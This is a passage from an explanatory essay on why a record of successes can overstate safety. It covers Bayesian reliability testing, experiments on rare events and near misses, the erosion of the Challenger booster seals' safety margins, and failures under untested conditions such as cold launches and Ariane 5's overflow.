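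These are worst cases, and in this example confidence does not fall below its starting point of 75% until about 160,000 tests. The worst-case prior also ignores the possibility that the software is much better than the developers' goal, but confidence can decline even when the prior includes that possibility. A companion paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), used three complete priors for the failure probability, including arbitrarily low values. An assessor with a small doubt about independence again became more confident at first and then less so, and Salako and Zhao proved that the worst-case confidence eventually approaches zero. A suspicion that failures and successes tend to alternate had no noticeable effect, because a long run of successes is evidence against this.

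Confidence does not decline in this way if the software may have no faults at all. Faultless software is certain to pass every valid test, so a clean run of any length is never an unlikely result for it. If the assessor's 75% belief in the example were that the software had no faults, confidence would keep rising towards 94%. Salako and Zhao think this belief can be reasonable for a reactor protection system simple enough to be perfect, but not for the software that drives an autonomous vehicle.

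Confidence would still never pass 94%, because worthless tests produce almost the same record as perfect software. More clean tests cannot distinguish the two, so the assessor has to check the tests themselves. A few failures can help, because they prove that the tests can expose a fault and that the checking software can detect one. But failures are also evidence of a higher risk, so the assessor then needs many more successes. In Salako and Muhammad's example with a uniform prior, a single failure raises the number of demands required from 4,602 to 9,229.

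## Do people read more safety into a run of successes than it shows?

They often do, but this is hard to prove because a run of successes is evidence of safety, and people who feel safer afterwards may be right. An experiment has to show that perceived risk fell further than the evidence justified.

### How much safer should people feel?

A run of successes can justify only a small reduction in the estimated risk. In the earlier example of a shuttle design with even odds of being flawed, the average risk is about 1 in 200 before the first flight and about 1 in 230 after 24 safe flights, which is 12% lower. A manager who concluded that the risk had halved would be reading too much into the record.

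A run of successes is no reason to feel safer if people already know the odds and the odds don't change. In Russian roulette with one bullet, six chambers and a fresh spin each time, a player who has survived three rounds still has a one-in-six chance of being shot in the fourth.

A *near miss* is an event that could have ended in disaster and did not, partly by chance. It can be a reason to raise or lower an estimate of risk. Suppose hot gas damages a shuttle's seals on 1 flight in 1,000 if the design is sound and on 1 in 10 if it is flawed, and that 1 in 10 damaged flights ends in disaster. An engineer who thinks there is a 10% chance of a flaw should put the risk of disaster at about 1 in 920 per flight. If the first flight returns with damaged seals, the chance of a flaw rises to 92% and the risk to about 1 in 110. An engineer who notes only that the crew came home would slightly lower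 the estimate. But if nobody knew how likely the shuttle was to survive such damage, the safe return would also be some evidence that it can.

Experimenters can deal with this problem by giving people the exact odds, so that a success should change nothing, or by calculating the correct estimate and comparing it with the one people give. They can also check whether people take bigger risks without having lowered their estimate of the danger.

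### Learning a risk by sampling it

Most experiments on risky choice give people the odds in writing. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) had some people discover the odds for themselves. Half of their 100 students, at the Technion in Haifa, read descriptions of pairs of options. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, one for each option, and each click showed an outcome drawn at random from that option. They could click as often as they liked before choosing an option to play for real money, at two cents a point. For each problem, there were 25 students in each group.

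| Choice | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 points for certain, or a 10% chance of losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| Gain 3 points for certain, or an 80% chance of gaining 4 | 36% | 88% |
| Gain 3 points for certain, or a 10% chance of gaining 32 | 48% | 20% |

The students who sampled chose as if the rare outcome were rarer than it was. They accepted the gamble more readily when the rare outcome was bad (losing 32 points, or gaining nothing in the second problem) and less readily when it was good.

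Much of this came from small samples. The median student clicked 15 times per problem, or about seven times per button, and small samples tend to contain too few rare events. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from an option with a 10% chance of some outcome, about 392 will see it less often than the expected two times, and about 323 will see it more often. Across all six problems, 78% of students saw the rare event less often than its true probability implied. In the first problem in the table, all 12 students who saw the large loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with six of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected.

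Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that small samples explain almost the whole effect. They separated three possible causes:

- **Sampling error:** the outcomes a person happens to see differ from the true odds.
- **Judgment error:** the person misjudges how often those outcomes occurred.
- **Weighting:** the person judges the frequency correctly but gives it too little weight in the choice.

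Fox and Hadar repeated the experiment with 46 students at Ben Gurion University and also asked them to estimate the probabilities. The estimates closely matched what each student had seen, with a median correlation of 0.97. Fox and Hadar then compared the choices with prospect theory, the standard account of choices from written odds, in which people give small probabilities too much weight. The theory matched 40% of choices when they applied it to the true odds and 63% when they applied it to the students' own estimates. So these students apparently gave rare events plenty of weight when they knew about them, though more than a third of their choices still didn't fit the theory.

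Fox and Hadar call sampling error a statistical phenomenon rather than a psychological one. This fairly describes how the samples came out, but people can still make a mistake by taking a small sample at face value. After seven draws without a loss, the observed loss rate is zero, but the rule of succession gives an estimate of 11%, and the 95% upper confidence bound is 35%. The students' estimates stayed close to the rates they had seen, so most of them probably made little allowance for having so few draws.

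A student in the experiments who never drew the loss of 32 points had no way of knowing that it was possible, but NASA's managers knew that a shuttle flight could kill its crew. Ignorance of the outcome therefore cannot explain their low estimates. But even at the engineers' figure of 1 in 100, most programmes would get through 24 flights without a loss, so managers who judged only by their own programme's losses would usually underestimate the risk.

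Some evidence suggests a psychological effect on top of the sampling error. Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws into two halves and used each half to predict the final choice. The later half predicted 75% of choices and the earlier half 59%. If people rely mostly on recent experience, a rare disaster will usually have little influence on them even when it is in their record. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, also argue that the effect goes beyond sampling error, so Fox and Hadar did not settle the question.

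Giving people the statistics does not always make them more cautious. Yechiam, Rakow and Newell (2016) describe an example in *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive summaries*. After the Loma Prieta earthquake in northern California, people who insured their homes lowered their estimates of the risk as information about where and how often earthquakes happen became public. These homeowners may have been too worried before, so the drop alone is not evidence of bias. The paper also reports an experiment on whether summaries of rare bad events can cause such a drop.

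### How people judge near misses

In a record of safe flights, near misses are the events most likely to reveal a problem, but people often judge them as if they were successes. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Ratings after a near miss were similar to those after a success, and both differed significantly from ratings after a failure.

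Pilots make similar judgments about flying. *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons from close-calls* (Dolan, 2019) describes a study in which Stephen Walmsley and Andrew Gilbey asked 142 pilots to read about fictional flights. In each story, a pilot without a licence to fly on instruments took off in questionable weather. Some flights were uneventful, while in others the pilot flew into poor visibility and either turned back safely or crashed. Participants thought the pilots who crashed had made worse decisions and taken more risk than those whose flights were uneventful. They judged the pilots who turned back much like those whose flights were uneventful, although the decision to take off was the same in every version.

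Walmsley and Gilbey asked another 62 pilots to predict how three planned flights would end. Ten days later, the researchers revealed the outcomes and asked the pilots to recall their predictions. The pilots tended to remember being more confident of the actual outcome than they had been, whether the flight ended safely or crashed. A safe outcome may therefore also mislead people into believing they had always expected it. Walmsley cautioned against generalising too far, since most of the participants flew small aircraft and had limited experience.

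Dillon and Tinsley also tested whether near misses change the risks people choose to take, as well as how they judge someone else's decision. In one experiment, every participant saw the same failure data, but only one group read a paragraph about earlier near misses. In another version, students ran a vehicle's daily operations for payoffs and could consult estimates of wheel damage. Participants with near-miss information chose the riskier option more often, and Dillon and Tinsley traced this to lower perceived risk. But these participants did not necessarily lower their estimate of the probability of failure.

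This is better evidence of a mistake than a fall in perceived risk alone would be. If participants had treated the near misses as evidence that the vehicle was tougher than they thought, their estimates of the failure probability should have fallen too. Dillon and Tinsley considered that explanation, a form of Bayesian updating, and concluded that people felt safer without necessarily changing their estimates. They suggested that the feeling comes from associations in memory, while the estimate comes from following rules.

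However, the experiment does not show which group chose better. If the participants without near-miss information were too cautious, feeling safer could have improved the others' decisions. Judging the riskier choice wrong also requires comparing its expected gains and losses with those of the safer one.

Later studies differ on what causes the effect. Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events*, attributes it to base-rate neglect, which means giving too much weight to the case at hand and too little to how often such events usually happen. On this account, people's beliefs about the risk are wrong, as well as their feelings. Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019), in *Near-losses in insurance markets*, found that near-losses had no effect on how individuals valued insurance. They changed supply and demand only under strategic uncertainty,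 when people could not be sure what others in the market would do. If lucky escapes generally made people feel safer, they should have affected the individual valuations too.

### Disasters that almost happened

A near miss can make people take more risk or less, depending on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied only near misses that ended well by chance, excluding last-minute rescues. Their scenarios involved a household deciding whether to evacuate before a hurricane, a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and an oil rig in the path of a dangerous storm. Some participants had little experience of such hazards, and others had real expertise. Participants who saw the near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the later danger and took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster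 that almost occurred were more inclined to protect themselves.

In *How near misses influence disaster decision-making*, Dillon-Merrill calls a near miss "resilient" if it looks like evidence of safety and "vulnerable" if it shows how close people came to harm. If a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city and does no damage, residents may conclude that the city is safe. They are more likely to prepare for the next one if they are told what harm the storm nearly did. She believes that near misses change how dangerous an event seems, or how bad people expect its consequences to be, more than how likely they think it is.

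Whether people should feel safer after a near miss depends on what it tested. A house that stands through the full force of a hurricane has passed a test of its strength. If the hurricane turns away at the last moment, the house is no more likely to survive the next one. People go wrong when they treat that kind of luck as evidence of resilience.

Experts can make this mistake too. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) describes an experiment on flood insurance with members of the public and experts in risk analysis and natural disasters. In both groups, people who had experienced a near miss chose less insurance than people who had not, even though the information they received suggested that the risk was high.

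But some close calls do deter people. In the two experiments of *Near-Miss Deterrence*, with 2,049 participants, people who cheated once and narrowly escaped punishment then reduced their cheating about as much as people who were punished, while those who escaped by a wider margin did not reduce it. A narrow escape from punishment is easy to recognise as a close call, which may be why the people who had one became more careful and Dillon and Tinsley's participants did not.

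*The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) found a weaker version of the same response in a computer game. It combined seven experiments in which 841 students chose where to live for 400 rounds. One of the three villages was safe, and each house in the other two had a 0.9% chance of damage per round. Players were slightly more likely to move after a disaster that hit neighbouring houses but not their own. Damage to their own house had a much larger effect.

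The screen showed the exact odds throughout the game, so neither event was a reason to change an estimate of the risk. Players who moved only because of a near miss were therefore reacting to luck, as people do when a lucky escape makes them careless, except that these players became more cautious. In the half of the game where the risky villages paid less on average, moving to the safe one was a good decision anyway. The results count against any general claim that near misses make people reckless, but they also suggest that a near miss warns people less effectively than a loss does.

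### Airlines that learned from near misses

Organisations can learn from near misses too. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) studied large American airlines, using data from 1990 to 2007. According to Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed*, the airlines learned from a near miss when it belonged to a recognised category that had already caused accidents. They risked missing the lesson when the near miss fitted no category or belonged to one that nobody considered especially dangerous.

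This is roughly what we would expect from the laboratory work. If a type of event has already killed people, airline staff know how it can end and can easily see the next one as a near disaster, while an unfamiliar event is easier to dismiss. Learning from near misses can therefore only partly replace learning from accidents, since the airlines learned best about dangers that past accidents had already exposed.

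Southwest Flight 1455 crashed at Burbank, California, in March 2000 after its pilots made a steep, fast approach, known as a "slam dunk", to a runway that was short for a Boeing 737. The aircraft broke through a metal blast fence, crossed a street and stopped near a gas station. Investigators concluded that the accident would probably not have happened on a longer runway. Earlier landings had shown that the approach could work, but they gave pilots little idea of how much room for error was left.

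Even an airport that counts near misses carefully may not know whether to be worried or reassured. Madsen and colleagues cite a month of monitoring at four American airports, during which no two aircraft collided on a taxiway but some came within three seconds of a possible collision:

| Airport | Aircraft interactions | Near collisions | Near collisions per 100,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
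| New York (JFK) | 148,883 | 8 | 5 |
| Minneapolis-St. Paul | 64,607 | 6 | 9 |
| Memphis | 16,433 | 5 | 30 |
| Atlanta | 253,360 | 21 | 8 |

They ask whether Atlanta's near collisions mean that a crash is more likely there, or that its staff are better at safely moving aircraft close together. They also describe near collisions as 31% more common at Atlanta than at Minneapolis-St. Paul, which does not fit these counts. Near collisions were about 11% less common per interaction at Atlanta.

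To tell skill from luck, the airports would need to know how often a near collision turns into a real one, and they can't estimate that rate well from a month of data. If each near collision was an independent trial, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that one becomes a collision is 13% for Atlanta, which had 21, and 45% for Memphis, which had five.

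## How can success lead an organisation to raise its own risk?

A run of successes can change a system as well as people's opinion of it. Managers who decide that a system is safer than it needs to be may trade some of that safety for lower costs, heavier loads or a faster schedule. The next success then comes from a slightly more dangerous system, and it seems to justify another cut in safety. Starbuck and Milliken based their account of the Challenger accident on this process, *fine-tuning*.

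### Three views of what a success means

Starbuck and Milliken compare three theories of how past success affects future success.

One theory is that success has no effect on risk. This assumes that the odds are fixed and that people neither improve nor grow careless. Feynman's comparison of the shuttle to Russian roulette rests on the same assumption, as do most simple calculations from a safety record, including the rule of three.

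Another theory is that success makes the next success less likely, because people relax when things go well and take more care after a failure. People often reason this way after an accident, when they say the organisation had grown complacent.

The opposite theory is that success makes the next success more likely. This view comes naturally to people who run a system, because they know how much work went into it, and NASA's managers generally reasoned this way. They could have meant that practice makes the system safer, or only that each success is evidence that it was safe all along. That evidence is usually weak, as it was for the shuttle's first 24 flights.

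### How safety margins disappear

Engineers can't predict everything that will happen to a system, so they make parts stronger than their calculations require and add backups. Managers have to deliver results on a budget, and a safety margin that nobody has used for years can look like waste. Starbuck and Milliken trace fine-tuning to engineers and managers pursuing these partly conflicting goals while both try to learn from experience.

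A useful safety margin can go unused for a long time. If a shuttle needed a particular backup on one flight in 200, it would have an 89% chance of flying 24 missions without needing the backup. A manager who then removed it would probably see the next flight succeed too.

Acclimatisation makes each cut in a safety margin easier to accept. People who live with a hazard gradually stop finding it alarming, and they compare each change with the last successful flight instead of the original design. A 5% cut may seem minor, but ten successive 5% cuts remove about 40% of the margin.

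Fine-tuning changes the system itself, unlike what Vaughan calls the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people come to accept warning signs as normal.

### The history of the shuttle's seals

Morton Thiokol drew on the success of the Air Force's Titan III, one of the most reliable solid-fuel rockets ever made, when it designed the booster joint that destroyed Challenger. Both rockets had cases made of steel segments, with the rim of one segment fitted into a groove in the next and a rubber O-ring sealing the gap. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the Titan also had insulation that fitted tightly across the joint, so its O-ring was not meant to take the main force of the hot gas. The shuttle's O-rings were meant to take that force, and only putty protected them.

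Thiokol added a second O-ring as a backup, and NASA officials praised the design for its reliability. But the shuttle's booster was wider than the Titan, and its combustion pressure was a third higher, according to *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. The extra ring also required a longer joint, which bent more easily, and this bending could stop the backup from working.

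The problem appeared in a 1977 test, more than three years before the first flight. Engineers filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times its operating pressure, expecting this to squeeze the joint shut. Instead the joint opened by up to 0.052 inches, and the seals leaked. Thiokol argued that they had leaked only in the last few of 20 pressure cycles, and called the test "a complete success" in its report. Two engineers at Marshall, Leon Ray and John Miller, wanted a redesign and warned of "catastrophic failure". When Ray consulted the company that supplied the O-rings, its engineers were surprised that the seal had worked so well.

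Marshall's managers stayed with the design, mainly because test firings of the whole motor kept succeeding. By 1980 Thiokol had fired seven motors on the ground without a leak. These tests were easier on the joints than a launch, partly because engineers had crawled inside the assembled motors to fill gaps in the putty.

In 1980 NASA listed the second O-ring as a working backup, although it acknowledged in the same document that nobody knew whether the ring would seal once the pressure passed 40% of the expected maximum. After further tests, Marshall concluded in 1982 that it might not. NASA then reclassified the joint as one where a single failure could destroy the shuttle. Its rules required a backup, so officials waived that requirement in March 1983, a week before the sixth flight. They justified keeping the joint partly by the Titan's success with one O-ring. Even then, several managers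 believed that the backup would work unless the parts happened to fit together unusually badly.

NASA also began flying boosters with thinner walls that year, and then a more powerful motor, so that the shuttle could carry heavier payloads. The joint was stiffer than the walls around it, so it opened when they bulged under pressure. Thinner walls and higher pressure would tend to open it further. An early test of the lighter case, in which the joint moved only 0.030 inches, had somewhat reassured Thiokol. These changes are the clearest example of fine-tuning in the history of the seals, because they reduced the safety margin in order to increase payload.

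### Damage on successful flights

Nobody had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings, but on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, it burned 0.053 inches into one of them. This remained the deepest erosion found on the main O-ring of a joint between segments, yet officials did not report it at the top-level review for the next flight. After more damage on the tenth flight, Thiokol argued that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches. An O-ring had still sealed in a laboratory test with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion. NASA accepted this margin of about 5% as a reason to keep flying.

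In June 1985 engineers took apart a joint at one booster's nozzle and found that the main O-ring had eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum. The backup O-ring had eroded too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, explained that the calculation applied only if the main O-ring sealed, and this one never had. He imposed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for every later flight.

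Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, told Mulloy that this result should have made him doubt the analysis of the other joints. Mulloy replied that the leak test on the damaged joint had been too weak to reveal a bad seal, and that a stronger test would solve the problem. Another commissioner asked whether NASA had relaxed its standard for flight as it saw more erosion than it had expected, and Mulloy agreed that it had.

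The leak tests were themselves part of the problem. After assembling a joint, workers pumped air between the two O-rings to check that they sealed. Putty could hide a leak, so NASA raised the air pressure, but the air also blew holes in the putty. During launch, these holes could direct jets of hot gas at the O-rings. The commission found that damage at the nozzle joints became much more common as the test pressure increased:

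| Leak-test pressure (pounds per square inch) | Flights with damage at a nozzle joint |
|---|---|
| 50 | 12% |
| 100 | 56% |
| 200 | 88% |

The comparison is imperfect because NASA had also switched to a different putty in 1983. But engineers at NASA and Thiokol knew that the tests made holes in the putty and that the holes could lead to erosion. They accepted the higher pressure to be sure that each joint had passed its leak test. This changed the system between one successful flight and the next, although it was not fine-tuning in Starbuck and Milliken's sense, since the aim was to make the joint safer.

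### Repairs that came too late

NASA and Thiokol were planning repairs well before the accident. In April 1984 NASA asked for a formal review of the seals, but Thiokol did not give its final response, a briefing, until August 1985. In it, Thiokol recommended faster work on the erosion problem and concluded that it was safe to keep flying. Thiokol then set up a task force and proposed 43 designs for the joints between segments and 20 for the nozzle joints.

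Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned his managers that July about the policy of flying "without fear of failure" while engineers looked for a solution. He feared that a leak in one of the joints between segments could kill a crew. In October another Thiokol engineer, Robert Ebeling, began a report on the task force with "HELP!" and complained that only eight to ten engineers were really committed to the work.

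In December Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, though the repairs were unfinished. Brian Russell, who wrote the original request, told the commission he did so "because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch, someone at Marshall recorded the problem as closed. Mulloy said the closure was a mistake, but because of it the launch constraint did not come up as an open issue at the shuttle's final reviews.

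Fine-tuning explains only part of this history. The commission traced the problem to a faulty design that existed before the first flight. NASA's later estimates of the shuttle's total risk also show no increase over the first 25 flights, though they may be too rough to capture changes in one joint. The successes that did most to keep the faulty design from being changed came from the Titan and the early test firings, before the shuttle had flown.

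### A risk that rises after every success

This example uses invented figures to show how badly a safe record can mislead people when the risk is rising. Suppose the risk of losing a vehicle is 1 in 1,000 on the first flight, and managers respond to each success with a change that raises the risk by 20%. An analyst who sees only the record assumes the risk is constant and estimates it with the rule of succession.

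| Safe flights so far | Chance of reaching this point without a loss | Analyst's estimate for the next flight | Actual risk on the next flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 14.3% | 0.25% |
| 10 | 97% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| 15 | 93% | 5.9% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 83% | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| 24 | 67% | 3.8% | 7.9% |

The analyst's estimate starts far too high, but it falls with every flight while the actual risk rises. After 21 flights, the actual risk exceeds the estimate. By the 25th flight, the actual risk is about 8%, 80 times what it was at the start, and the estimate is less than half the actual risk. There is still a 67% chance of reaching this point without a loss.

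The flight record barely shows this change. If the risk had stayed at 1 in 1,000, the chance of 24 safe flights would have been 98%, only about one and a half times the chance if the risk rose. The safe flights would therefore give little reason to change their mind to someone who had suspected from the start that managers were cutting safety margins.

A cautious analyst who used the 95% upper confidence bound would do better for a while. After 24 flights the bound is 11.7%, still above the actual risk. But by the 27th flight the actual risk is 11.4% and the bound has fallen to 10.9%.

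The risk on later flights depends heavily on how much each success raises it. If each success raised the risk by 10% instead of 20%, the risk on the 25th flight would be just under 1%. Managers cannot tell from the flights alone which case they are in, so they need to examine the changes they have made.

### Do organisations learn more from success or failure?

The shuttle is only one case, so it cannot show how often success makes organisations less safe. In *The Paradox of Success*, Audia, Locke and Smith (2000) studied American airlines and trucking companies whose markets changed radically after deregulation. Companies that had been more successful were more likely to keep their old strategies, which hurt their performance. In a laboratory version of the study, people who had succeeded were more confident in their strategies and sought less information from critics.

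This supports the idea that success makes people overconfident, but it is weaker evidence for fine-tuning, because the companies got into trouble by changing too little when their circumstances changed. Fine-tuning involves repeated changes to a system that already works.

Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, cite two studies suggesting that past successes lead organisations to look for minor improvements close to what they already do, while failures lead them to search more widely. They also cite Madsen and Desai's study of satellite launches, which found that the chance of a successful launch rose with the number of past failures. If these findings hold, an organisation with a perfect record may lack its best source of lessons.

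However, Bennett and Snyder doubt the usual method behind such findings. Researchers often use the numbers of past successes and failures to predict whether the next attempt will fail. Bennett and Snyder tried this on random data, with 1,000 attempts that each had a 1% chance of failure regardless of what had happened before. With this method, past failures still seemed to make the next attempt safer and past successes seemed to make it more dangerous.

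This happens because of how the data are arranged. From the attempt after the third failure up to and including the fourth failure, the number of past failures stays at three while the number of past successes keeps growing. The fourth failure therefore comes when the count of successes is at its highest. The same is true of every stretch that ends in a failure, so the method gives the false result that successes lead to failure. Running totals also make the usual test of statistical significance unreliable, so meaningless results pass it far too often.

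The criticism applies equally to evidence that success leads to failure and to evidence that organisations learn useful lessons from failure, because the flawed method tends to produce both results at once.

Bennett and Snyder then examined American liver transplants from 1989 to 2011. Under the usual method, hospitals appeared to learn from patients who died within a day of surgery. But when Bennett and Snyder replaced the real outcomes with random ones, the apparent learning was about twice as strong. They also analysed more than 111,000 transplants with a method based only on recent operations, and found little evidence of learning. If anything, a death within a day raised the chance of another at the hospital's next transplant by about 0.7 percentage points, from a usual rate of about 1%.

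Bennett and Snyder acknowledge that this does not prove that organisations fail to learn from failure. Earlier studies often used extra controls that might reduce the problem, and the transplant data covered whole hospitals rather than individual surgeons. A method that uses only the last few operations could also miss slower improvements, such as a rocket redesign that might take months after a failed launch. The statistical evidence therefore leaves it unclear how much organisations learn from success or failure.

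### Practice can make a system safer

One objection to the fine-tuning account is that experience often makes people better at their jobs. New rocket designs, for example, fail far more often in their first few launches than later. An organisation that has completed 24 flights may have trained its staff better, improved its procedures and fixed many small faults.

Greater skill could offset some of the damage from fine-tuning. If, in the illustration, practice lowers the risk by 10% after each flight while managers' changes raise it by 20%, the risk grows by a net 8% per flight. It is then about 1 in 160 on the 25th flight, instead of 1 in 13. The risk would fall if practice reduced it by more than the changes increased it.

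But successful operation mainly gives people practice at things they do every time. A launch team can become very good at preparing a rocket without learning how much damage its seals can survive. Rockets also improved largely because engineers fixed the causes of failures.

### Does hindsight make the decisions look worse?

Another objection is that people who know about the accident give too much weight to the warnings that preceded it. *The Challenger Accident* argues that investigators "tended to read history backwards" and ignored good news about the joint. Managers at Marshall had the results of many successful tests and believed they had studied the problem properly. Alex McCool, who ran the laboratory responsible for the boosters' structure, later said that the good results had kept everyone from taking the bad ones seriously enough.

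The investigators put more blame on poor communication. The Presidential Commission found that the officials who made the final launch decision did not know about the recent problems with the seals. Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, said that if he had known in 1982 that the backup was unreliable, he would have insisted on a redesign. The history of Marshall disputes this emphasis and says that Marshall's managers passed on their conclusion that the joint was safe. If that is right, better communication alone might not have prevented the accident.

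According to Aerossurance, Vaughan expected to find malpractice, but interviews and 122,000 pages of NASA material led her to a subtler explanation.

Starbuck and Milliken argue that fine-tuning happens because people with different goals are trying to learn from experience. Each reduction can look reasonable when someone makes it, so nobody needs to have been reckless. Starbuck and Milliken are therefore not merely blaming managers in hindsight, and replacing a few careless people might not solve the problem.

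Their claim that fine-tuning continues until a serious failure is harder to defend. They studied a programme that suffered a disaster, and organisations that stopped cutting their margins in time would attract less attention. Even within NASA, the shuttle's software group had kept up its rigorous testing.

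## What if the record never met the conditions that cause the failure?

A safe record can mislead even when nobody has changed the system. Many failures occur only when a *triggering condition* is present, such as extreme cold or a rare sequence of keystrokes. Until that condition arises, a system with a fatal flaw may run as well as one without.

If a failure can happen only under one condition, its probability has two factors:

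chance of an accident = chance of the condition × chance of failure when the condition is present

Suppose a delivery drone has made 10,000 trips without a crash, 20 of them in freezing fog. By the rule of three, the upper confidence bound on its overall crash risk is 3 in 10,000 per trip. Only the 20 foggy trips are evidence about flying in fog, and they give an exact upper bound of 14% per foggy trip. If fog stays equally rare, the two bounds are consistent, because 0.2% of 14% is about 3 in 10,000. If the operator expands to a region where a quarter of trips are foggy, the bound on crashes in fog rises to 3.5% of all trips, more than 100 times as high.

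| Foggy trips among the 10,000 | Bound on the risk in fog | Bound if a quarter of trips are foggy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 25% |
| 1 | 95% | 24% |
| 5 | 45% | 11% |
| 20 | 14% | 3.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 0.7% |

In general, if *m* of *n* trials met the condition, the bound on the chance of failure under that condition is about 3/*m*, however large *n* is. (When *m* is small, the exact formula is better.) If *m* is zero, the record provides no evidence about this chance, and the drone might crash every time it meets fog.

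### Reliability in a particular environment

A system's *operational profile* is the set of inputs and conditions it encounters in use, along with how often each occurs. The failure rate depends on this profile, so the same system can have a different rate under different conditions. The usual definition of software reliability, which *Software Reliability Theory* gives, therefore specifies the environment as well as the length of time.

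A program that starts in the same state and receives the same input normally produces the same result. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* explains how it can still have a failure probability by comparing each run to drawing a ball from an urn. Each ball is labelled with an input, and it is white if the program handles that input correctly and black if it fails. The balls never change colour, so chance affects only which ball is drawn. A user with different inputs draws from an urn with a different mix of balls.

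Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in another, because nobody could measure how demanding an environment is for software. Engineers can often make this calculation for a mechanical part by testing it under heavier loads than it will carry in service.

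### Challenger and the cold

Before Challenger's last flight, the seals in the booster joints had never been colder than 53°F at launch. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident estimated that the joint that failed was at about 28°F. Sorting the earlier flights by joint temperature shows how little of the record came from cool launches:

| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with seal damage in the joints between segments | Bound on the risk of losing the shuttle |
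|---|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 | 14% |
| 53°F to 63°F | 4 | 4 | 53% |
| Below 53°F | 0 | none to count | 100% |

On the night before the launch, managers compared the temperatures of only the flights that had suffered damage. Those temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. The managers left out the undamaged flights, all of which had launched at 66°F or above. The commission concluded from the full record that damage was almost certain below 65°F. Inspectors had examined the boosters from 23 flights, and the pair from one other flight was lost at sea. Seven of the 23 flights had damage, including the four coldest. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four being among the seven was about 1 in 250.

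There was also a physical reason to worry about cold. When a booster ignites, the gap at the joint widens, and the squeezed O-ring has to spring back fast enough to fill it. The commission found that an O-ring at 75°F recovers its shape five times as readily as one at 30°F.

Estimating the risk at 31°F, the temperature forecast for the joint, still meant going far beyond the data. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data*, call the extrapolation "enormous". The Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* shows one way to attempt it, by splitting the failure of a joint into four steps:

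1. Hot gas erodes the main O-ring. A curve fitted to the flight data puts this at 95% for each joint at 31°F, with a 90% interval from 50% to 100%.
2. Gas leaks past the eroded ring. This had happened in 7 of 24 cases.
3. The gas erodes the backup ring. This had happened in 2 of 7 cases.
4. The eroded backup fails. This had never happened, and there had been only two chances for it to happen.

The first three steps together have a probability of about 8% per joint, and the shuttle had six such joints. If an eroded backup failed a quarter of the time, the 90% interval for the chance that at least one joint would fail is about 1% to 12%. If it always failed, the interval is about 4% to 40%. The calculation also assumes that cold affects only the first step, and there were too few cool flights to establish that.

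The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley did a similar analysis of the 23 flights and found strong evidence that cold increased damage. They estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F, compared with at least 2% at 60°F. These estimates depend on the same kind of extrapolation, but the warning did not depend on exact figures. Even with a 13% chance of failure, Challenger would probably have returned safely, and officials could then have cited a successful launch in extreme cold.

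NASA and its contractor already had the temperatures and the damage reports. After the January 1985 flight at 53°F, a briefing for a later launch included a warning that low temperature had made leaks more likely. The contractor first advised in writing against launching below 53°F. Following that advice would have kept Challenger within the temperature range of earlier flights, but the commission found that the officials who approved the launch did not know about it.

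### Ariane 5 and a faster trajectory

The European rocket Ariane 5 was destroyed about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. Its guidance unit used software that had worked well on the previous rocket, Ariane 4. The official inquiry board, chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to one calculation in that software.

The program converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. On Ariane 4, the number never came near that limit during the part of the flight when the calculation ran. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed about five times as fast, so the number grew too large and the conversion failed. The guidance unit shut down. Its backup, which ran the same software, had failed the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read an error message as flight data and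 swung the engine nozzles so far that the rocket broke apart.

The calculation had no use after lift-off. Ariane 4's engineers had let it run for about 40 seconds into the flight so that they could quickly restart a countdown that was interrupted late. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but the board presumed that its developers kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

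Ariane 4's flights therefore gave almost no evidence about Ariane 5's trajectory, though they were good evidence about Ariane 4's own. More flights of the older rocket would not have helped, because the value could not reach the limit on that rocket. Engineers had identified seven conversions that might overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to save computing time, and reasoned that those values were physically limited or had a large margin.

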